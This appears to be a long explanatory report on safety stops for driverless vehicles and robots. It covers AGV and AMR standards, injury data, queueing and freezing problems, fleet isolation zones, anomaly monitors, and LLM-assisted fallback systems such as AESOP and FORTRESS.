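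The investigators recommended training workers about the hazards of these vehicles and including the manufacturer's safety requirements in written company procedures. A vehicle could also be designed to stay stopped until somebody presses a reset button from a place where they can see the whole vehicle. That would have suited this case, but it would be a nuisance in a busy aisle where pedestrians stop vehicles all day. A designer could instead require a reset only after a long stop, since pedestrians usually move out of the way sooner than debris is cleared. Someone who reaches the debris before the stop is long enough to require a reset would still be at risk.

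### American standards and European law

ISO 3691-4 covers both AGVs, which wait until an obstacle is gone, and AMRs, which may drive around it. The United States has a separate standard for each type, B56.5 for AGVs and R15.08 for AMRs. Pilz cites the 2019 edition of B56.5. Part 1 of R15.08, now in its 2026 edition, covers the robot itself, and Part 2, from 2023, covers the installed system and its use.

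Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union, the legal requirements for machinery will change on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory and replaces a directive from 2006, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The old directive assumed that every mobile machine had a driver or operator.

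The European Union's new text lists two safeguards for autonomous mobile machinery. One is an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it. The other is equipment on the machine that detects "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle in its vicinity", if the obstacle could endanger people or animals or make the machine unsafe to operate. The second safeguard would cover a pallet that could tip a vehicle's load onto somebody, but not an empty carton that would only be crushed.

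Several other requirements also affect driverless vehicles:

- A steering failure must not make an autonomous machine unsafe.
- A machine that drives itself to a charging station must not create a risk of hitting people or other machines on the way.
- The instructions must specify where the machine is meant to travel and work, and where its danger zones are.
- If sensor data controls safety operations, the technical documentation must describe the system's capabilities and limitations where appropriate, along with how the manufacturer tested it.

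The last requirement could make manufacturers document the gaps in a scanner's coverage. A separate section requires a supervisory function. A white paper from HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, describes this function as a way for a supervisor to receive information about a machine remotely and stop it safely. A remote stop lets someone intervene when the onboard sensors miss a hazard, although halting many vehicles at once can cause problems.

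The rules for safety functions that use AI are less settled. A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus stopped the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act from applying directly to machinery. According to the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system doesn't recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes.

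### What the injury records contain

American records contain fairly few injuries from mobile robots, but they don't include the number of robots in use. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) draws on severe injury reports to OSHA, the federal safety agency. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) draws on insurance claims, and Layne used a national census of deaths at work.

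| Study | Records | Robot-related cases | Cases with mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 7 (17%) |
| Sanders and colleagues | US severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | 77 | 23 (30%) |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 64 (6%) |

The percentages are shares of robot accidents, so they don't measure how dangerous a mobile robot is. Measuring the danger would require the number of robots or, better, their operating hours. Suresh and colleagues could not even calculate injuries per worker, because they did not have reliable employee counts for every employer.

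The 23 severe accidents work out at about three a year, but the rate per vehicle depends on how many vehicles were in use, and that number is missing. With 10,000 vehicles, the rate would be roughly one accident per 3,500 vehicles per year, and with 100,000 it would be one per 35,000.

All three counts are probably too low. OSHA's *Severe Injury Report* estimates that the severe injury data cover about half of American workers, and the data include only hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses. The Ohio claims leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and may be among the most likely to run big fleets. In another 75 claims, Suresh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the robot was mobile. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched for words such as "robot" and "AGV", but not "AMR".

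The trade association MHI's *5 Ways AGVs Enhance Safety In Plants, Warehouses* counts only six AGV deaths in OSHA's records over three decades, the last in the early 1990s, and attributes most of them to improper use. That count does not include the Washington State death and is hard to reconcile with Layne's seven deaths, unless several of those involved machines MHI would not call AGVs.

The published data also don't show how often a safety stop failed. The 23 accidents in the severe injury reports caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet, which are consistent with a vehicle running into or over somebody. But a broken foot could result from a short protective field, a slippery floor, a smaller field at a dock, or a person already being beside the vehicle. One Ohio claimant reached under an AGV for a safety switch and a wheel ran over his hand, which a protective field in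 front of the vehicle would not have prevented.

Maintenance is a known danger with robots in general. Layne found maintenance mentioned in 24 of the 41 deaths, and 12 of those 24 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Most of the robots were stationary, so the proportion may differ for vehicles. But when an object stops a driverless vehicle, a person often comes over to remove it, and the protective field may not cover the place where that person kneels.

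None of the three sets of records includes near misses or successful stops. MHI also says that AGVs do less damage to goods and buildings than forklifts. Testing whether AGVs injure fewer people would require the number of injuries per operating hour for AGVs and forklifts, ideally at the same sites and on the same tasks.

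## When does stopping cause trouble of its own?

A safety stop removes the immediate danger of a collision, but the vehicle then blocks the aisle until it can move again. Other vehicles queue behind it, people have to guess what it will do next, and its load may be in a worse position. These problems can also affect safety, because the people running a site that loses a lot of work to stops may be tempted to shorten the protective fields.

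### One blocked vehicle and the queue behind it

AGVs typically run in a single lane or in two opposing lanes, so they queue behind a blocked vehicle just as carts on tape do. Bostelman, Shackleford and Cheok studied this problem at NIST in *Obstacle Detection and Avoidance from an Automated Guided Vehicle* (2014). An MHL News article based on the same research, *New AGV Capabilities are Safety Driven* (2014), gives the example of a piece of broken pallet that lies in the lane until a supervisor picks it up.

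Total delay rises faster than the duration of the blockage. Suppose a lane carries one AGV a minute and a box blocks it for 10 minutes. Ten AGVs are waiting when somebody removes the box. If they leave at three a minute while one more arrives each minute, the queue takes another 5 minutes to clear, and the total delay is 75 vehicle-minutes. A 20-minute blockage causes 300 vehicle-minutes of delay, because the queue grows twice as long and lasts twice as long.

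NIST researchers addressed this problem by enabling an industrial AGV to drive around an obstacle. They kept the manufacturer's controller and added a planning program. Two laser scanners fixed in the building located the obstacle, the program computed a smooth curve around it, and the controller drove the AGV along that curve. In a handful of runs, the AGV stayed within about 60 mm of the planned points on straight sections and strayed further in the bends. If another obstacle entered the new path, the AGV's own safety sensors stopped it as usual.

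Passing can fail when two AGVs approach each other, because each may detect the other and stop. NIST's program could give one AGV priority and treat the floor it would pass over as a boundary for the other. AGVs could pass only in areas the fixed scanners covered, and only where the lane had room for two vehicles. Not everyone in the trade wanted vehicles to leave their lanes. Several AGV manufacturers told MHL News that fixed lanes near workers were ideal for safety.

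A long queue can also cause a deadlock, in which each vehicle waits for floor space that another one occupies. For example, a queue may grow back across a junction and block a side aisle. If the queue in the side aisle then blocks the first queue's way out, nothing moves even after somebody removes the box. The dissertation *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) compares ways of handling deadlocks in simulated warehouses with different layouts, aisle lengths and numbers of AGVs. One approach is to redirect a vehicle before the deadlock forms.

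Lienert, Stigler and Fottner expect a single failed robot to reduce a fleet's throughput only slightly if the other robots have alternative routes and the control software has a suitable way of handling the failure.

### Five layers of forklift safety

ILIAD, a European research project that ran from 2017 to 2021, tried to make forklifts respond to people before a stop became necessary. Molina, Mannucci and colleagues, in *The ILIAD Safety Stack*, describe five layers:

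| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Slows or stops the forklift when the safety laser detects anything too close |
| 2 | Limits speed near people, using data on the injuries that impacts cause |
| 3 | Classifies an encounter with a person and makes paths near that person more costly |
| 4 | Projects an arrow on the floor to show where the forklift is steering |
| 5 | Plans routes that fit the way people usually move through the building |

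The first layer is an ordinary safety stop. It slows or halts the forklift if an object lies where the forklift will be within the next two seconds. If something comes within 0.4 metres, it cuts power to the motors and applies the brake.

Layer 2 starts to act when a person is within 4 metres. For each part of the forklift that could hit the person, the software uses the effective mass behind that part and the shape of its surface to look up the highest speed that test data suggest won't cause injury. If the forklift is going faster, it slows down.

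The third layer distinguishes six kinds of encounter, such as passing on the left or crossing from the right. A forklift that is about to cross someone's path drops to its minimum speed. If the risk stays high for more than 15 seconds, the software requests a new route.

For layer 5, the team recorded people for four days from a forklift while an operator used it for normal work. The resulting map showed unwritten traffic rules, including a clockwise flow around one set of shelves.

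The team then tested a forklift in a food warehouse in Örebro, Sweden, with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second. It drove a route of about 100 metres five times with each combination of layers:

| Active layers | Runs completed | Median average speed | Median layer 1 activations per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.25 m/s | 0.21 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.22 m/s | 0.27 |
| 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.25 m/s | 0.18 |

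With layer 1 alone, somebody had to press the emergency button during one run. With layers 1, 3 and 5, one run ended because the forklift was interrupting the warehouse's work and another because it got stuck. The medians leave out these failed runs, so the median of 0.22 metres per second overstates how well layers 1, 3 and 5 performed together. Five runs per combination are too few to rank the three combinations.

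The team switched off Layer 2 in all of these runs because it had no safety certification, and tested it only in a simulation of the warehouse with four pedestrians. Adding it there lowered the average speed by roughly 20%, which would stretch a 400-second trip to 500 seconds. But it also cut the forklift's median speed near people by at least half, and halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy of an impact. Layers 3 and 5 made no further difference to the average speed, possibly because the narrow aisles left few other routes.

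In a simulation by Molina and colleagues, a forklift with only the stopping layer (layer 1) was almost as fast as one in an empty warehouse. The loss came from slowing down near people. The result doesn't support their claim that the usual stop for every obstacle, though safe, is highly inefficient. Stopping probably caused little delay because the forklift's top speed was low. At 0.3 metres per second, a two-second field is only 60 cm long, so people seldom enter it. A forklift driving at 1.5 metres per second would need a much longer field and would stop more often.

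Maps of human movement may be more useful where a robot has a choice of routes. In *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026) use them to predict where people will walk next and reroute the robot before it meets the crowd. They tested the method on data from a real shopping mall and in a simulated museum.

### The freezing robot problem

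A robot can also stop even when its safety system has not been triggered. In 2010 Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described what they called the freezing robot problem. In a dense enough crowd, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes a needless detour, even though a person could walk through.

One cause is that uncertainty about a person's position grows the further ahead the planner predicts. Suppose a person is walking down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide, and the planner's estimate of their sideways speed could be off by up to 0.3 metres per second. After six seconds, the person's centre could be up to 1.8 metres to either side of the predicted position. Allowing half a metre for the width of the body, the area the person might occupy is 4.1 metres wide, so the planner treats the whole corridor as full.

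*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that even perfect prediction of people's movements would not solve this problem. Trautman's planner chooses the path with the lowest expected cost, which depends on the path's length and on how close it comes to people. Even if the planner knows everyone's future path exactly, it has to fit its own path into the remaining floor space. The floor area is fixed, so each additional person reduces that space and raises the cost of the best remaining path. Uncertainty raises the cost further because it spreads each person's possible positions over a larger area.

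Suppose four people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast down the 4-metre corridor with equal gaps. Each gap is 40 cm, so a robot 70 cm wide can't get through. But if the two people in the middle each move 20 cm aside, the gap between them becomes 80 cm. People make room for one another like this all the time, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed doesn't account for it.

Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together:

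p(all paths) ∝ ψ · p(robot's path) · p(first person's path) · p(second person's path) · …

The factor ψ makes combinations in which two paths come close together less probable. It is a product over every pair and every time step of

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, the term is 0.01 if two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h and almost 1 at three times h. The most probable combination is often one in which everyone gives way a little, and the robot follows its own part of it. If a person doesn't give way, new measurements gradually outweigh the assumption and the robot goes round.

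Trautman tested planners for steering a robot through crowds in 488 runs in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, using overhead cameras to track the people. At densities approaching one person per square metre, the best planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler one that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. In one case, the robot was so cautious that it hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

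The remedy doesn't carry over easily to a warehouse. Pallets can't move out of the way, and a heavy forklift that relies on people to do so is more dangerous than a small cafeteria robot that does the same. The remedy also requires accurate tracking of everyone nearby, which onboard sensors may not provide.

A robot may also freeze for more ordinary reasons. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a planner with two almost equally good routes that recalculates at every cycle and each time rates waiting as slightly better than committing to either. Large safety margins can have the same effect by ruling out the first step of both routes. A rule that makes the robot keep to its last choice unless another is clearly better would prevent some of these freezes, but not those caused by safety margins.

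Making the planner keep moving can cause collisions. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a simulated factory in which a robot using Nav2 shared the floor with up to 50 pedestrians. With 10 pedestrians, it kept about a metre away from them and hit nobody. As the crowd grew, it passed closer to people to keep making progress, and with 50 it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. That was only 0.041 people per square metre, far below the cafeteria's density, so crowd density alone is a poor predictor of when a planner will fail.

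A halted robot can also confuse the people around it. In *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study, a cleaning robot stops in a stream of passengers at an airport gate. The passengers can't tell whether it is letting them pass, so they start to walk round it. The robot then starts moving too, and a mother and child have to hurry to get past.

### Isolating a few cells

Sometimes a person or a supervisory system stops a whole fleet because of a fault in one place. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, October 2026) tests a more limited response. The control software marks a small rectangle of the floor as a dead zone, and any robot already inside must stay there while the rest of the fleet keeps working.

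The simulated floor was a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Robots travelled between cells on the border, at least 50 cells apart, and received a new job as soon as they finished one. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the software announced a dead zone at a random time between steps 166 and 333, always on the remaining path of at least one robot. The researchers repeated every setting with 30 random seeds and compared three main responses:

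- In a full emergency stop, every robot halts where it is and does no more work.
- Under basic isolation, a robot whose path crosses the zone drives on until it enters the zone, and stops there. The others continue, and new jobs avoid the zone.
- Under the escape rule, a robot follows its path to the edge of the zone, drives round it counterclockwise and rejoins its path on the other side.

Robots following the escape rule provably won't collide, but only if the original plan keeps every pair far enough apart. The required distance is 2P + 1 cells, where P is the number of cells in the ring around the zone. A single-cell zone has a ring of 8 cells. An escaping robot can be at most 8 cells from where the plan would have put it, so two escaping robots can end up as much as 16 cells closer together than planned. They can't meet if the plan keeps them at least 17 cells apart. A zone of 3 by 3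 cells has a ring of 16, so the required distance is 33 cells.

The researchers also tried the escape rule with shorter distances, for which they have no proof. These are the results for 15 robots:

| Response | Minimum spacing, in cells | Jobs finished, 1 × 1 zone | Jobs finished, 3 × 3 zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full emergency stop | none required | about 50 | about 50 |
| Basic isolation | none required | about 210 | about 210 |
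| Escape, proven spacing | 17 to 33 | 74 | 38 |
| Escape, P + 1 | 9 to 17 | 120 | 75 |
| Escape, P / 2 | 4 to 8 | 160 | 125 |

The proven escape rule finished fewer jobs than basic isolation because it keeps robots spaced apart from the first step, whether or not a zone ever appears. The spacing for the smallest zone allowed only about five of the 15 robots on the inner grid at once, and the spacing for the largest allowed about half as many. With the largest zone, the rule finished fewer jobs than a fleet that stopped for good about a quarter of the way through. But it lost at most one robot, the one already inside the zone, while basic isolation lost one or two.

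With 25 robots and a single-cell zone, the shortest spacing led to collisions in one of the 30 runs. The middle spacing had none, and Ogorelysheva and colleagues suggest it as a possible compromise. But 30 runs without a collision are weak evidence, because even if the true rate were 5%, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing none.

The gap between 50 and 210 jobs depends heavily on the assumption that stopped robots never restart. In a normal run, each robot finishes 14 or 15 jobs, so 15 robots finish about 0.22 jobs per step. If the fleet restarted after 100 steps, it would lose about 22 jobs and finish around 195 instead of 50. Basic isolation reduced the total by 10 to 16 jobs, so a full stop that ended within roughly 45 to 75 steps would have reduced it by no more. With cells a metre wide and robots driving at a metre per second, that is about a minute. Inspecting a site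 and restarting a fleet may well take longer, so isolation could still be much better, but the simulation doesn't measure how much better.

The simulation also leaves out people and forklifts, allows only one zone at a time, and delivers messages to the robots instantly. The software announces the zone, so the study does not address how a robot or a person would detect the fault and decide how much floor to close. Basic isolation also sends robots into the closed area, which may be acceptable around a broken robot, but not if the zone contains an injured worker or a chemical spill. A real system would probably stop the robots at the edge, where they might block the way around.

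Kiva's staff closed off part of a floor for the electrician in much the same way, using software that already reserved cells for each robot. The study adds a proof and measures how much performance drops with the spacing the proof requires.

### When the halt is the hazard

An emergency stop can itself cause a collision. Ogorelysheva (2024) writes in *Mitigating Emergency Stop Collisions in AGV Fleets in Case of Control Failure* that the stop typically shuts the vehicles down at once, and some types then move in an uncontrolled way. Suppose an empty AGV needs 0.6 metres to stop, and a loaded one 0.7 metres behind it needs 1.5 metres. If both lose power at the same moment, the loaded one hits the empty one.

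Ogorelysheva compares three ways to prevent collisions when vehicles stop. The vehicles can continue along their planned paths until they can all stop without colliding. The software can also calculate several alternative sets of paths, or it can check for possible stop collisions during the original planning and avoid them. The first method keeps vehicles moving after a stop order, so it would be a poor choice if the order was given because a person was under a wheel.

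A forklift that loses power while its pallet is half on a shelf may leave the pallet hanging over the aisle. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that stopping a physical action midway can create risks, and that engineers should approve in advance a way to end each action. The forklift, for example, might finish the last few centimetres of the movement and then stop. The paper recommends testing a system by interrupting it at random points and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan.

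If a fire alarm halts a fleet immediately, some vehicles may block doorways or an escape route. A site could have them drive to marked waiting places first, but only if the routes are clear and the vehicles can still determine their positions.

Legged robots need their motors to stay upright, so a stop that cuts power at once (category 0) can make one collapse, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A controlled stop lets the robot sit down before the power is cut, but its motors and software have to keep working until it does.

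### The same problem on the road

When a driverless car's software can't continue safely, it puts the car into what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually by slowing down, pulling over or stopping. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which this caused trouble. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. In 2026 a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the way of an ambulance crew near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas.

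Tandon and colleagues chose these cases from news reports, hearings and court records because the stops went wrong. They don't say how many stops prevented a crash, so the cases show that the hazard exists but not how common it is. Warehouses have an advantage over roads because their operators can decide beforehand where vehicles may wait and can keep trained staff nearby.

### Why a stop is still the usual default

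The argument for stopping is that it requires little information. To drive round an object, a vehicle must establish that the other lane is free, that nobody is about to enter that lane and that its own position estimate is right. An unmapped object may be a sign that some of this information is wrong.

A rough calculation shows how reliable the alternative has to be. Let C be the cost of a stop, H the cost of the harm if the alternative goes wrong, and q the probability that it does. Leaving aside the time the alternative takes, it is better only if

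q · H < C

If a stop costs $10 in lost work and a collision costs $100,000, an alternative to stopping is worth using only if it fails at most once in 10,000 times. Engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Few sites could collect that many for each kind of object. The same requirement applies to a fallback that a language model chooses on the spot.

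Stopping can be the worse choice when the stop itself does damage. If cutting the power would drop a load worth $20,000, the alternative can fail up to one time in five and still be better, as long as it puts no person at greater risk. Approved endings therefore make sense for known situations such as a half-finished transfer, where engineers can test a few fixed movements beforehand.

Researchers who tried to reduce stopping mostly kept the stop as a backup. NIST's AGV still halted if something entered its new path, the ILIAD team ran every test with layer 1 on, and Ogorelysheva and colleagues propose using dead zones in addition to the emergency stop. An approved ending also requires the vehicle to identify its situation correctly. For example, a forklift that has lost its position can still brake, but it can't safely drive to a waiting place.

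## Can a robot tell that its input is unfamiliar?

A robot can detect some kinds of unfamiliar input, but the monitors published so far either raise too many false alarms or have been tested too little to replace a safety stop. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the robot can still rely on its inputs and outputs. It usually turns the latest data into a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Monitors differ mainly in whether they compare the data with the stored map, earlier images or a list of hazards.

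### Comparing the scan with the map

A robot with a stored map can compare the range each laser beam measures with the range expected from the map. *Correspondenceless scan-to-map-scan matching of homoriented 2D scans for mobile robot localisation* (2021) describes an error measure based on the relative difference between the two. If the error exceeds a preset threshold, the software halts the robot and tests random candidate positions near the current position estimate.

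A simple score of this kind is the average of |z − z*| / z* over all the beams, where z is the measured range and z* the expected one. The row of pallets that caused the localisation error can also make this score misleading. At the true position, 5 metres from the wall, 35 of the 60 beams measure 4 metres instead of 5, an error of 20% each, so the score is 35/60 × 0.20 = 0.117. At the wrong position, 4 metres from the wall, those 35 beams match the expected range and the other 25 measure 5 metres instead of 4, an error of 25% each, so the score is 25/60 × 0.25 = 0.104. With a threshold of 0.11, the monitor would raise an alarm when the position was right but not when it was a metre off. With a threshold of 0.10, it would raise an alarm in both cases, so the alarm wouldn't show whether the position was right.

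Much smaller changes can also affect such scores. *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling* (2025) discusses a related score, the distance from the end of each beam to the nearest occupied cell on the map. An open door can affect this score, especially if the scanner doesn't cover a full circle. *Reliable-loc* (2024) reviews earlier detectors of localisation failure and notes a gap in lidar research.

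A scan check can catch a wrong position, a moved rack or a large unmapped object. It misses any spills, holes or clear glass that the scanner doesn't detect.

### Scoring an image against earlier ones

A monitor can learn what normal camera images look like. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for a robot that reads gauges. They trained a world model, here a network that predicts the next camera frame from the current one, on videos of successful readings. The software compresses each frame into a set of numbers and scores each pair of consecutive frames by the difference between the predicted numbers and the real ones. A video's score is the highest score of any pair in it.

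The threshold is the 90th percentile of scores from 45 other videos of successful readings, so about nine in ten of those videos score below it. The researchers built a second model in the same way from videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. A new video that scores above both thresholds resembles neither group, so the monitor labels it an anomaly.

| Threshold | 53 anomalies | 37 known failures | 45 successes |
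|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 91% correct | 92% correct | 91% correct |
| 95th percentile | 77% correct | 89% correct | 76% correct |
| Highest calibration score | 0% correct | 0% correct | 9% correct |

Raising both thresholds made the monitor worse on all three groups. A successful reading has to score low on the success model and high on the failure model, and a higher threshold makes the second condition harder to meet. The anomalies were images with glare, shadows or blur, from the same two sites and the same month as the other videos. The test therefore provides good evidence about poor images but little about unfamiliar objects.

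### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar relation

A scene can be hazardous even when every object in it is familiar. A robot may have passed many people and many ladders without trouble, but if it bumps a ladder with a person on it, the person may fall. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that checks for such combinations.

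An object detector first describes in words what is near a given spot. An embedding model then turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The software compares this vector with the vector for a named hazard, such as "worker injury". The score is a distance:

d = 1 − cos(angle between the two vectors)

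Engineers set the threshold using descriptions of safe scenes. Suppose they have 100 descriptions and accept 5 false alarms. They might find that 95 are at least 0.40 from "worker injury" and use 0.40 as the threshold. If "person" is 0.52 away, "ladder" 0.47 and "person on a ladder" 0.33, only the last is close enough to raise an alarm, and the planner keeps the robot away from that area.

Each hazard has its own threshold, so false alarms can accumulate. If each of ten thresholds wrongly flags 5% of safe scenes, the monitor could flag as many as half of all safe scenes, assuming no two thresholds flag the same one. The check also depends on the object detector. If the detector reports a person and a ladder but not that the person is on the ladder, the description omits the danger.

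### When unfamiliar input matters

Sinha and colleagues argued in 2022 that engineers should judge unfamiliar data by its effect on the whole robot. In their example, a delivery drone's vision software fails to detect a distant bird because the breed is unfamiliar, which probably makes no difference. If it fails to detect a nearby tree, the drone may crash. A monitor that measures only how unusual an image is cannot distinguish these cases.

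The same applies in a warehouse:

| | Probably harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | A new poster on the wall | A person on a ladder in the aisle |
| Ordinary input | An empty aisle | A familiar pallet just round a corner, approached at full speed |

The effect also depends on how the robot uses the data. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) made a simulated robot fail at pushing a block by changing the block from blue to orange. A safety scanner would respond the same way to both blocks if they reflected enough of its light.

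Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a system can meet unfamiliar input even within its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its designers claim it is safe. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside that domain, but a European sign too rare for the model to have learned is inside it. A monitor that checks only whether the car has left its domain would not flag the rare sign.

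Sinha and colleagues also point out that errors during a trip are related. A robot may tolerate one missed detection, but vision software trained in daylight may miss the same object in image after image at night. The robot's response needs checking too, since a drone that lands because its camera is unreliable shouldn't land on a busy road.

Judging data by its effect is harder than measuring how unusual it is, because the monitor has to predict what the planner will do with a wrong label, and unfamiliar conditions can make that prediction wrong too. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. Its model predicts a clear path, its planner takes it, and the robot has too little time to stop. Sinha and colleagues conceded that many existing methods were rules of thumb or could not be verified once conditions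 changed.

As a practical compromise, a robot can run a quick test for unusual input, then a slower test of whether that input matters. But the quick test runs all day, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

### Thirty-six needless stops a shift

Suppose a monitor checks its input once a second during a ten-hour shift, which makes 36,000 checks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises 36 false alarms. If each one stops the robot, there is a needless stop about every 17 minutes. If the shift also contains two real anomalies and the monitor detects 95% of them, it raises 1.9 correct alarms on average. The share of alarms that are real is

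1.9 / (1.9 + 36) = 5%

A fleet of 100 robots would make 3,600 needless stops in a shift. Staff who find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20 may start to ignore the alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 19,000 checks for half the alarms to be real.

Many experiments use much looser thresholds. If engineers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal data, 5% of normal checks raise a false alarm. At one check a second, that is one false alarm every 20 seconds on average, or 1,800 in a ten-hour shift.

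Another solution is to limit the rate of false alarms per run instead of per check. Ward and colleagues smooth the score over 50 time steps, take its highest value in a complete run, and set the threshold so that at most a chosen share of normal runs raises an alarm. A robot that makes a trip every five minutes makes 120 trips in a ten-hour shift, so with a limit of 5% per trip, it would average at most six false alarms per shift.

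Engineers can also require several alarms in a row. If errors on successive checks are independent, this works extremely well:

| Alarms required | Needless stops per shift | Anomalies detected | Share of stops with a real cause | Added delay | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 95% | 5% | none | none |
| 2 | 0.036 | 90% | 98% | 1 s | 1.5 m |
| 3 | 0.000036 | 86% | over 99.9% | 2 s | 3 m |

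(The detection rates assume that the anomaly is in view for exactly the required number of checks.)

In practice the errors are not independent, because glare that causes one false alarm will often still be there a second later. If half of all false alarms are followed by another on the next check, the 36 false alarms form about 18 runs, 9 of which last at least two checks. Requiring two alarms in a row then reduces the needless stops from 18 to 9, and only about 17% of the remaining stops have a real cause.

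Checking ten times a second would reduce the delay added by requiring three alarms from 2 seconds to 0.2. But images a tenth of a second apart are even more alike, so each check adds less new evidence.

How much a false alarm matters depends on how the robot responds to it. Ho and colleagues write in one place that avoiding false alarms is more critical for safe deployment, and in another that false alarms are preferable to misses. Their robot may only zoom in its camera and try again after a false alarm, whereas a false alarm on a forklift in a single lane could block the aisle.

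### AESOP: a quick check and a slow one

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, an early system that combined the two steps and was tested on a drone. An object detector describes the camera image in words, and a small embedding model turns the words into a vector. The software compares this vector with stored vectors from normal flights to compute an anomaly score. The simplest score is the negative of the highest cosine similarity to any stored vector, so a higher score means a less familiar scene. The usual threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores that normal scenes get when compared with one another.

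After an alarm, the software sends the description to a large language model, which decides whether the drone should continue or use one of several fallbacks, such as landing elsewhere.

The answer takes time, and a moving drone may become unable to reach some fallbacks while it waits. AESOP therefore plans a path to every available fallback and makes the paths identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest wait the designers allow for. The drone follows this shared part while it waits, usually slowing down, and can still reach any of the fallbacks when the answer arrives. The researchers prove that it will reach the chosen one if the answer arrives within K steps and the drone moves as its model predicts.

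AESOP reached the language model's chosen fallback in all 500 simulated scenarios. A planner that prepared fallbacks but did not account for the delay succeeded in 23%, and one that started planning only after it detected the danger succeeded in 15%. This is strong evidence for planning around the delay, but the test did not measure whether the language model chose the right fallback.

A text-only test of that judgement used unusual situations for an air taxi, some dangerous and some not. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, was right in 90% of cases, but in a separate timing test its answers took almost 19 seconds on average. The drone averaged 2.5 metres per second in one simulated flight, and at that speed it would travel 47 metres while waiting for an answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds but was right in only 77% of cases. Both models are now far out of date, so these figures are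 mainly of historical interest.

To set a time limit for the real drone, the researchers sent 500 test queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo and chose 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of the answers. The drone had to land on a red box among clutter. When an unfamiliar keyboard triggered an alarm, the language model correctly let the drone continue. When another drone was on the red box, the test drone went to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding area. No answer exceeded the limit, but the researchers tested only a few scenarios and did not specify what the drone should do if an answer came too late.

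The quick check improved more from a wider variety of normal scenes than from a larger number of them. For a warehouse robot, data from one trip down every aisle may improve the check more than data from a hundred trips down the same aisle.

### FORTRESS: preparing the fallback in advance

FORTRESS relies on a separate monitor to detect the initial trouble. It does most of its slow computation before that monitor raises an alarm, and uses its own hazard check to decide which places the robot should avoid.

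During normal operation, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, searches the camera view for places that match a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". The software calculates their positions from depth data and stores them. Another model lists possible hazards, and the software sets a threshold for each. After an alarm, a path planner looks for a route to a stored place that avoids physical obstacles and hazardous areas. If it can't find one, it tries another place.

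The timings on a real drone show how much this preparation saves:

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List hazards | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Set thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check for hazards | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

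A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 1.9 metres during the last two steps, more than the 1.7-metre protective field calculated earlier for that speed, so it would have to slow down while planning. Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS has no fixed allowance for waiting, and its planning time varies.

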